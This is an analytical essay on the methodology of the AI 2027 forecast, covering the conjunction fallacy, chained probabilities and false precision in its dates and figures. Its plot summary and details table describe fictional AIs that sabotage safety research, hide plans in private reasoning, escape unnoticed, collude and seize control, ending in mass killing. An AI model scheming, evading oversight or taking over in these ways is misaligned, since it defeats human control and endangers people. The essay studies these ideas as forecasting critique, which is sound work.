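# Methodological objections to month-by-month AI scenario forecasting

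## AI 2027 and the terms needed to judge it

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence (AI), written as a story. It opens in mid-2025, runs month by month through 2027, when AI comes to outperform people at every kind of mental work, and continues to 2030 and beyond. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, published it on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, working with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Readers have argued ever since about whether AI will develop that fast, and about whether narrating a technology's progress month by month is a sensible way to forecast it. These are separate questions, because whether a forecast turns out to be right depends on luck as well as method.

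### The story

In "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain decides in 2025 to concentrate on AIs that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its models speed up its work on better algorithms by 50%. China, short of advanced chips, pools its researchers and computers in one national effort, and in early 2027 it steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of OpenBrain's best model. At about the same time OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Copies of it then help to build the next models. By the autumn the newest of these, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging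 their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the New York Times in October 2027. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story forks at that vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. The successor wins the government's trust, comes to run much of the economy, and in 2029 strikes a sham peace deal with an equally misaligned Chinese AI. The joint system created by the deal uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4, catches them telling contradictory lies, shuts the model down and builds a weaker replacement whose reasoning people can read in English. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans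 at every mental task, still arrives in April 2028. This time it is loyal to its owners, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

### How the authors wrote it

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls writing a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo, who had tried the form in a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". The team started from the present, asked what would happen next, and wrote the first period (up to mid-2025). They repeated this for each following period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again, many times according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. They had no particular ending in mind. They first wrote the race ending, which they found the most plausible continuation, and later added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome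 from roughly the same premises. Lifland says the team spent a while trying to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but had trouble producing one that seemed realistic.

AI 2027 was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the roles of companies, governments and AIs. In the version that AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting from the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they regard it as the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction. The sessions then go in different directions. In some, governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The second half of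 the published story therefore follows one path through a period for which the authors' own exercises kept producing different outcomes.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and technical AI work. The counts vary, and the AI Futures Project also mentions hundreds of reviewers, "more than a dozen" exercises and over 30 runs of the game. The people it thanks include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI methods, so being listed is evidence that someone commented, not that they agreed.

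Alexander rewrote several drafts of AI 2027, including the final one, to make it readable. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he disclaims credit for the forecast itself. Because the vivid prose came largely from someone who was not doing the forecasting, a gripping passage reflects Alexander's skill as a writer and is no evidence that the events it describes are likely.

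The website accompanies the scenario with a panel of figures that change as the reader scrolls. By late 2026, for instance, it shows OpenBrain with annual revenue of $35 billion and a power requirement of 6 gigawatts. There are also research supplements on computing power, the date of the superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that date, the goals that AIs might acquire, and security against theft. According to Lifland's account on AXRP, the computing figures and the team's best guess about AI goals went more or less straight into the scenario, but the supplements on dates and speed came later. Those later supplements influenced the spacing between some milestones, but mainly they set out reasoning the authors already had. The authors made few changes in response to them because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

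### What the authors claimed for it

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, they called the scenario their "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like, and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also wrote that they had tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant depicting "one of many possible futures". They did not intend either of the scenario's two endings as a recommendation.

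AI 2027 is less confident about its later predictions. Up to the end of 2026, it relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and standard test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up AI research, so progress departs from those trends, and AI 2027 warns that this is much harder to predict. During that year, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that this could happen up to about five times faster or slower, a range of roughly ten weeks to five years. By October 2027, it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. The preface to the PDF edition concedes that "much of this is guesswork".

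Lifland later explained more precisely on AXRP that the story was meant to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. On the largest matters, such as the government's involvement and whether the AIs would be misaligned, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely. They filled in much of the rest knowing that each specific choice was improbable.

*AI 2027* is therefore a scenario forecast, that is, a dated story of one possible future, offered as a prediction. Scenario planning also produces stories about the future, but planners use them to prepare for several different futures without predicting any one of them. A port authority might imagine one decade in which trade booms and another in which a tariff war halves it, and then look for investments that would pay off in both. If neither decade comes about, the planner has not made an error, because the purpose was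 to find a robust plan. But if the events in a scenario forecast do not happen, or happen in a different order or five years late, that counts against the forecast.

AI 2027 is not scenario planning, even though it has two endings. Both endings share every event up to October 2027, including the date of the superhuman coder, the theft and the misalignment, so they offer nothing to a reader preparing for a world where AI research stalls in 2026. The endings also aren't equals, because the team wrote the race ending as the plausible continuation and the slowdown as the most likely route to a good result from the same fork. Lifland says another reason for including the slowdown was that a single ending might have made the team look more certain than it was.

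AI 2027 does borrow one argument from the planners. It compares its task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and calls the task impossible but still valuable, just as it is valuable for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. An officer can learn a lot from playing through an invasion without believing that a real one would unfold the same way. The comparison is therefore a fair defence of the exercise's usefulness, but it doesn't support the scenario's accuracy, which was the stated goal.

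### Mode, median and conditional probability

Much of the dispute over the scenario arises because the phrase "best guess" is ambiguous. A few terms from probability remove the ambiguity.

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. For example, a forecaster asked when a milestone such as the first superhuman coder will arrive might answer with the distribution below. The numbers are made up for illustration.

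| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| All later years together | 45%, spread thinly | 100% |

The mode is the single most probable value. Here it is 2027, the only year with a probability as high as 20%. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project uses "modal year" in this sense, to mean the year in which it thinks a milestone is most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The yearly probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029.

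Both answers accurately summarize the same beliefs, but they are two years apart because of the shape of the distribution. An event can arrive only a little earlier than expected, since it cannot arrive in the past, but it can arrive much later. That long tail of later years makes the median later without changing the mode. The mode can also be improbable. This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, yet the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year and a 70% chance that it will arrive later. Alexander made a related point in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggesting that readers treat the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that roughly four futures in five would go more slowly. By the same reckoning, arrival at the end of 2027 in the invented distribution would be 70th percentile fast.

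Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. To find it, divide the probability that both are true by the probability of the condition:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

Suppose 2027 ends and the milestone has not arrived. The forecaster had given that outcome a 70% chance and arrival in 2028 a 15% chance, so the chance of arrival in 2028 is now 15 ÷ 70, or about 21%. The new mode is 2028. The new median is later than 2029, because 2028 and 2029 together account for only 25 of the remaining 70 percentage points. The dates moved because a year passed without the event, even though the forecaster's view of how AI works is unchanged. A forecaster whose median keeps slipping has therefore not necessarily found a mistake in the original reasoning.

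The scenario is full of conditional claims, since "what would happen next" always means "next, given everything so far". The slowdown ending is strongly conditional, as Lifland describes it on AXRP as an attempt to see what success would look like if one assumes it happens. The tabletop exercises are conditional too, because every session assumes the superhuman coder and the theft. A conditional claim can be right even if its condition is late or never comes true. If a superhuman coder appeared in 2029 and a superhuman AI researcher followed within six months, the scenario would have been wrong about the date but roughly right about the sequence. A chain of steps can also be very unlikely as a whole even if each step looks reasonable given the one before.

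### The objections and the defence

Critics object that each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true, while often making it more convincing. They also argue that nobody has evidence about 2027 that can support dates to the month or figures to the gigawatt. Their third objection is that the title emphasized 2027 to the public when the authors' median forecasts were later, and Kokotajlo's had already moved to 2028. The authors reply that writing out one concrete story makes them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and commits them to predictions definite enough for others to dispute now and check later.

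## The objection that added detail makes a story less likely but more convincing

### The arithmetic of a long story

A conjunction is a claim that several things will all happen. It can never be more probable than any one of them:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder and China steals one of its models is also a future in which OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder. The probability of both events therefore cannot exceed the probability of the coder alone, and it is lower if there is any chance of the coder without the theft. This rule holds for any events, whether or not they influence each other.

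The formula for conditional probability gives the size of the loss. Rearranged, it reads P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and for a longer sequence the same step repeats:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

By the chain rule, a story's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones. Each step seems likely as the reader reaches it, but the whole story has a probability of about 11%. That rises to about 35% if each step is 90% likely, and about 60% if each is 95% likely.

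Nobody disputes this. AI 2027 contains far more than ten dated events, and its authors accepted that many of them were individually improbable. But the objection also depends on the psychological claim that detail makes a story seem more likely while actually making it less likely.

### Linda, Poland and the Californian earthquake

The main evidence for that claim comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported tests of the conjunction rule on more than 3,000 people. They used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts when comparing the two directly.

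Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller. Since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, that answer breaks the rule whatever one believes about Linda.

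Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by "representativeness". People judged how well each description fitted the sketch of Linda, and feminism fits it much better than banking does. When the researchers left out the sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. With the sketch included, the error was hard to correct. In another group, 65% preferred an argument based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist over one pointing out that some bank tellers are not feminists. When the researchers asked people which statement they would bet on for $10, 56% still chose the conjunction. Training in statistics helped more. When asked to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% of undergraduates rated the conjunction higher, but only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did.

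A detail can mislead by fitting a character sketch, but also by supplying a plausible cause, which matters more for forecasting. The researchers told 115 students that a health survey had picked a man, Mr F., at random. When asked which was more probable, 58% wrongly chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". The error rate fell to 29% when the researchers gave the age to a different man, Mr G., so that it could no longer help explain Mr F.'s heart attack. A narrative forecast consists largely of such explanatory links, because its author chooses each event partly to make the next one understandable.

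Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts directly. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of various events in 1983, on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. One half of the students estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake. (These averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large multiples.)

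The researchers then repeated the exercise with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension at an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high. The professionals made a smaller error of the same kind about oil, putting the chance of a 30% drop in American consumption at 0.22% and the chance of that drop together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

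Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and the result has two possible explanations. The invasion may have made the break in relations seem more likely than it was. Or the people who saw only the bare outcome may have guessed too low because they could not think of a way it could happen, while the mention of Poland supplied one. Tversky and Kahneman themselves describe the earthquake as a reminder that such a flood had a possible cause. If the second explanation is right, the detailed version helped readers take the outcome more seriously, although they should then have raised their estimate for the plain outcome at least as far. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the correct probability of either event. The same ambiguity affects AI 2027. Readers who finish it thinking that superhuman AI is more likely than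 they had supposed may have been misled by the prose, or they may never have thought before about how it could happen.

In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on a probability, but they warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. In their example, a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive or method makes the case more coherent but can only make it less probable. They also point out that a plan's success is easier to imagine than its failure, because success comes through one sequence of likely steps, while failure can come in many ways that are each unlikely.

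### What the fallacy shows

Some psychologists deny that choosing the feminist bank teller is an error of reasoning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, argue that participants answered a different question from the one the experimenters intended. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. Listeners also assume that a speaker says only what is relevant, and the sketch of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. So they reasonably take the question to be how well each statement fits the sketch.

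To check this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know it. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In a further study, with 90 students in Salzburg, some first judged how typical Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller, which gave them a use for the sketch of her before they reached the question about probability. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students asked to think aloud. When 20 others estimated how many women out of a given number fitted each description, none broke the rule.

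Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of this criticism with a bet that avoided the word "probability". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered $25 if a chosen sequence of colours appeared within 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which looks more like the output of a mostly green die but can only appear if the shorter sequence appears too. Of the students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence, an error that misunderstanding the word "probability" cannot explain. A meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), found that paying for correct answers raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.4, a small effect, and that larger payments worked no better than smaller ones.

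The two camps eventually ran experiments together, and in 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman published a joint study with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated it with 1,032 people and preregistered predictions. Each participant answered one question about Linda in the form of a count. Those asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers said about 10 on average. Those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" said about 19, and those given a wording that removed any ambiguity in "and" said nearly 20. Asking for counts therefore did not eliminate the effect among people who saw only one version of the question. But the same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and the effect disappeared in his case, with average estimates of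 about 18 in 100 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who were also artists.

So added detail can raise a judged probability, but not reliably, and figures from the Linda problem can't be applied to a forecast about AI. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to produce the error, so their percentages do not measure how often people make it in ordinary life. Still, the design of the experiments suggests that readers are most likely to make the error when they don't see a conjunction next to one of its parts, which is the usual situation outside the laboratory. Someone who finishes AI 2027 has seen only one version of the future, as the forecasters in Istanbul had, and nobody has asked them to estimate separately the chance that superhuman AI arrives in 2027 by any route.

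Asking people to estimate each part of a combination first may make them less likely to rate the combination as more probable than one of its parts. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's health survey that used percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students also estimated the share of men over 55 before considering the combination, the error rate fell to 31%. It fell to 11% when the survey also used counts out of 100 men instead of percentages. A reader of scenarios could similarly write down the probability of the plain outcome before judging the story that leads to it.

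### The objection applied to AI 2027

This criticism of futurists is much older than AI 2027, and people who consider AI dangerous have made it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, retold the Polish experiment in an essay called "Conjunction Fallacy". Yudkowsky concludes that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible even though it necessarily makes the event less probable, and invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. A companion essay, "Burdensome Details", argues that each added detail needs its own evidence.

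Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, applied this objection to the AI Futures Project's scenario in 2025. He had read a little of it in draft and admired it as a thriller, but as a forecast he considered it a "house of improbable longshots". He found the opening period reasonable but thought each later passage was less likely than the one before to happen by its stated date. He complained that the project had given no probabilities for other futures, and he compared readers of the scenario to the students who were given the Linda problem.

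He then offered a calculation. Suppose that the darker ending needs eight conditions, that each has a 5% chance, and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. Then the probability of the whole is

0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

or about one in 26 billion. Marcus calls the 5% figure generous and concludes that the chance of this ending within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero".

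Marcus's multiplication is correct, but he does not list the eight conditions or argue for giving any of them a 5% chance. He does mention several things the story requires, including reliable AI agents, a new way for AIs to reason in a private code of numbers instead of words (which AI 2027 calls "neuralese"), particular political choices, particular motives in the machines, and no effective human resistance. He assumes the conditions are independent "for simplicity", and the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If the conditions always occurred together or not at all, the answer would be 5%. If the first had a 5% chance and each of the other seven were 80% likely once the earlier ones had happened, it would be about 1%. Both answers, like Marcus's, are compatible with giving each condition a 5% chance on its own, and the larger is more than a billion times his.

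Marcus's figure of one in 26 billion applies only to one ending of one story, in which AI has replaced humanity with tame human-like creatures. Applying it to the danger from AI in general would go well beyond his argument. The same essay is far less dismissive of the idea that AI will match people at all. Marcus highly doubts that artificial general intelligence could come within three years but says he cannot promise that it won't come within ten.

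Marcus says that if any one longshot arrives late, everything after it moves back, but also that if any single step does not happen, the entire scenario falls apart. A delay makes the dates wrong but can leave the sequence of events intact.

### How multiplying can go wrong

Independence is a poor assumption for much of AI 2027, and Lifland explained why on AXRP. Nobody knows how much capability AI developers get for each unit of computing power and algorithmic improvement, and this affects both how long it takes to automate programming and how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. If programming is automated early, it will have taken relatively little input, which suggests that going from there to superintelligence will also take relatively little.

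An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a story has ten steps and there are two equally likely worlds. Each step has a 98% chance of happening on schedule in the easy world and a 62% chance in the hard one. Someone who doesn't know which world is real will give each step, taken alone, an 80% chance. Multiplying those ten chances gives 11%. But the whole story has an 82% chance in the easy world and less than a 1% chance in the hard one, which averages to 41%. The 11% figure is too low because it uses the chance of each step taken alone, while the chain rule uses the chance of each step given the steps before it. After nine steps have happened on schedule, the easy world is almost certainly the real one, and the tenth step has about a 97% chance.

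The correlation turns ten separate doubts into one larger doubt about whether AI progress is easy or hard. Someone with good reason to think it is hard should still give the story almost no chance. The correlation also applies only to steps with a common cause, and how easily AI improves tells us little about whether a committee of ten will split 6–4.

Yudkowsky, who had warned against piling up details, later warned against the opposite error. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from the 2016 American presidential election. The statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, the chance of passing all six is one in 64. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. The blogger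 jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver was probably picturing the later stages with his original beliefs about Trump rather than the beliefs he would hold after watching Trump win the earlier ones. A reference page, *multiple stage fallacy*, adds that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people, and that his error was probably in the estimates for the later stages.

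Two other habits can make the product too low. People feel uneasy about saying 98%, so they say 80% or 90%, and this small error becomes large when repeated over ten stages. Critics can also list a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. If Trump could have won the nomination while failing one of the six tests, that test did not belong in the multiplication.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid. By the chain rule, if the stages really are necessary and the conditional probabilities really are 80%, the answer is 11%. The "multiple-stage fallacy" is an error in choosing the inputs, so anyone who accuses a critic of it still has to say which input is wrong and what it should be. This is easy to do for Marcus's calculation, because he states his independence assumption openly and AI 2027's authors have a reason for rejecting it.

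A defender can also err in the other direction, by listing alternative routes to an outcome and so overstating its probability. Lifland did something like this on AXRP when he described the death of humanity in the race ending as "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything, with the biological weapon as just the mechanism the scenario uses. If five independent routes each had a 30% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 83%. If the true chance of each were only 10%, the total would be 41%, so overestimating each route would have doubled it. The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the mirror image of multiplying too many stages. Correlation makes a chain of steps more likely to hold, but it makes a list of alternatives less likely to contain a success, because the routes tend to fail together. If all five depend on whether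 AIs end up misaligned, the combined chance could be as low as 30%.

### Which details the core claim needs

Suppose someone writes forty mutually exclusive stories about the next few years, each with a 1% chance of coming true, and superhuman AI arrives before 2030 in all of them. The claim they share is at least 40% likely to be true, even though each story is 99% likely to be false. This is the best reply to the conjunction objection, because it explains how an author can expect the plot not to come true and still believe its main claim. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, made a similar point to Lifland on the show, saying that however the world turns out, it will contain many concrete things that looked unlikely beforehand. A detailed story in which AI research stalls in 2026 would also have a tiny probability, so a low probability for the whole plot does not distinguish good scenarios from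 bad ones.

This reply is limited because a single story doesn't show how many other stories share its core. Someone who has read only AI 2027 can't tell whether there are many or few, so readers have to estimate the core's probability from other evidence, such as the trends and models in the research supplements.

The scenario has two core claims, and each requires different things to be true. The first is that AI will go from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year. The second is that misaligned AIs will take control from people.

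| Detail in AI 2027 | Needed for superintelligence within about a year of the superhuman coder? | Needed for misaligned AI to take control? |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates programming, then the rest of AI research | Yes | No, if equally capable AI arrives another way |
| Each AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress | Yes | No, though it leaves less time to notice a problem |
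| These things happen in 2027 | No | No |
| AIs reason in neuralese | No, another advance could do the same job | No, though it helps them hide their plans |
| China steals OpenBrain's model | No | No, though it adds pressure to race |
| The AIs' goals conflict with human control | No | Yes |
| The AIs have the particular goals in the story | No | No |
| A committee votes 6–4 to continue | No | Someone must keep the AI in use, by whatever procedure |
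| The AIs kill people with biological weapons in 2030 | No | No |

Only for the row on particular goals has an author given a probability. In the scenario, the AIs come to want for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team gave this outcome "maybe 10% or 20%", and said that any single answer about an AI's exact goals would be unlikely. The takeover could still be more than 20% likely, because it depends only on the AIs having some goals that conflict with human control. To use invented figures, if the goals in the story had a 15% chance and four other troublesome sets of goals had 10% each, the chance of a conflict would be 55%. The real dispute is over how large these figures should be, and the team's estimate does not settle it.

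*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* does this kind of sorting, separating core disagreements with the scenario from minor ones. Its author doubts that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself unnoticed, but adds that this hardly affects the scenario. The author also treats the biological weapons as a minor issue, since AIs that powerful could have disabled the nuclear submarines and then ignored the harmless humans. The core disagreements are about speed and about abilities beyond the human range. The author questions why AI would make OpenBrain's research 50% faster in early 2026, rather than 10%, when software companies more often struggle to decide what to build than to build it. The author finds it fairly plausible that human researchers will one day have nothing useful to contribute, but would put this decades after June 2027. On this reading, most of the story is sober extrapolation,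 but it depends on three or four leaps.

Dropping the incidental details therefore helps AI 2027 less than the arithmetic might suggest. If a claim needs only four of the ten steps in the earlier example, its probability rises from 11% to 41%, but only if those four are as likely as the rest. In AI 2027 the steps that remain are the contested ones. Marcus's strongest objections are to these steps, and they don't depend on multiplying probabilities. He objects that thescenario names a series of ever better models without explaining how anyone builds them. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other AIs produce. Marcus accepted in 2025 that this method had worked well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but he saw no comparable way to produce or check data on, say, the effects of a 30% tariff on the world economy. He is arguing that one particular step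 has a low conditional probability. If he is right, the core claim is less likely even if every other detail in the scenario is certain, and saying that the details were only illustrative does not answer his objection.

AI 2027's stated goal was predictive accuracy, so its authors can't call its details illustrative too often. If an author takes credit for the details that come true and calls the rest illustrative, no outcome can count against the forecast. Giving the core claims their own probabilities, separately from the plot, avoids this problem. Even the broadest of those claims is uncertain. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, says that nobody associated with the scenario puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95%. It guesses that most of the scenario's authors are well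 below 90% for superintelligence before 2045. Superintelligence by 2030 can't be more probable than superintelligence by 2045, and requiring a Chinese theft and a 6–4 vote to happen first can't raise the probability.

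## The objection that monthly dates and exact figures claim too much precision

AI 2027 gives many exact dates and figures for its main events. For example, OpenBrain builds its superhuman coder in March 2027, and the coder makes research four times faster. Critics call this false precision, meaning that the dates and figures are more exact than the evidence allows. The criticism fits some of them better than others, because the monthly dates, the side-panel figures and the outputs of the supporting models come from different methods.

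### Months, panel figures and model outputs

*AI 2027* has headings for "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025", three for 2026, and then one for every month from January 2027. The headings become monthly just as the scenario stops relying on straight-line trends and warns that prediction is getting harder. There was a storytelling reason for this, since AIs are speeding up research by then and more happens in each month. But monthly headings give each event a date as well as a place in the order. An author can have good reasons to put the theft before the breakthroughs, but very weak reasons to date them to February and March.

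The figures in the side panel come from arithmetic on a single assumed path. For late 2026, the panel shows AI using 2.5% of American power capacity because the authors assume 33 gigawatts for AI out of a total of 1,340. The decimal place comes from the division and doesn't mean that anyone knows the 33 to within a gigawatt. Still, the late-2026 figures are among the better-supported numbers in the scenario, because the authors were extending measured trends up to that point.

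Some exact figures are meant only to show that an event is possible. To explain how China could steal Agent-2, AI 2027 describes about 25 servers that each leak 4% of a 3-terabyte file. At just under a gigabyte per second, each fragment of about 100 gigabytes gets out within a couple of minutes, without a conspicuous spike in the data centre's traffic. The whole theft could then take less than two hours, and the argument would still hold if a real thief used 40 servers.

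The supporting models produce dates by simulation. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder by giving most inputs a range, drawing a random value from each range, calculating an arrival date and repeating the process thousands of times. The result is a spread of dates with a median, which expresses uncertainty openly. It can still be falsely precise if readers treat the median as exact, or if the forecasters made the ranges too narrow or gave an important input no range.

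### What fixed two of the figures

In the story, AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026, so a week of work with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The pace rises to three times the rate without AI with Agent-2 in January 2027, and to four times that rate with Agent-3, the superhuman coder, in March. These figures are meant to cover everything, including time spent waiting for experiments to run.

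Nobody had measured how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Jurkovic's "current guess" was that chatbots and coding assistants had made it between 3% and 30% faster in 2022–2024. For the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median estimate was a speedup of 5.5 times, with an 80% chance that the true value was between 2 and 20. Lifland's median was 8.5 times, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. The story's fourfold speedup is below both medians, so it does not exaggerate what the forecasters believed. But a threefold or fifteenfold speedup would have fitted their beliefs almost as well.

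Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues later compared their model with the past, which required knowing how much earlier AIs had sped up research. Their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) accepts that there are no true values to compare with. They combined the estimates of six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, and got a speedup of 1.09 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, so the second decimal place comes from averaging guesses.

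*AI 2027* also forecasts that in 2027 only 4% of people will name AI when the polling company Gallup asks about the most important problem. Its authors defended this figure in a follow-up blog post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. They expected AI's most alarming abilities to stay secret, and they noted that even problems that worry many people get low scores on the Gallup question. Climate change had scored 1% the month before. They doubted that a new AI able to hack on its own would cause more than four times as much concern.

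That argument supports a low single-digit figure, but not 4% in particular over 2% or 6%. The extra exactness does little harm, because a reader who remembers "a few percent" has understood the forecast, a definite number is easier to score later, and nothing else in the story depends on it. The research speedup, however, affects the date of every later milestone. If the true speedup is 2 rather than 4, the events in the rest of the 2027 storyline take much longer.

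### A curve that largely fixed its own answer

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the models used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. The part most relevant to precision concerns a single curve.

The simpler of the two models uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, which Lifland and Jurkovic set at 80%. They started from METR's estimate of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, and asked when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon was 10 years of working time, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

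The answer depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a constant doubling time a probability of 45% and 50% respectively. They gave 45% and 40% to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% went to a slowing trend.) On the accelerating curve, the time needed for n doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

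where T is the first doubling time. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. That limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. The AI's present ability and the ability that a superhuman coder needs do not affect it at all.

Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, had already noticed the problem and complained that the trend was so strong that a model starting from "a sloth with an abacus" would still reach AGI within a few years. To test this, Johnson changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is too short for any human task. By the formula above, an AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches a 10-year horizon in 37 months, and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds reaches it in 45. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays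 the result by eight months, while with a constant doubling time it would delay it by more than 13 years.

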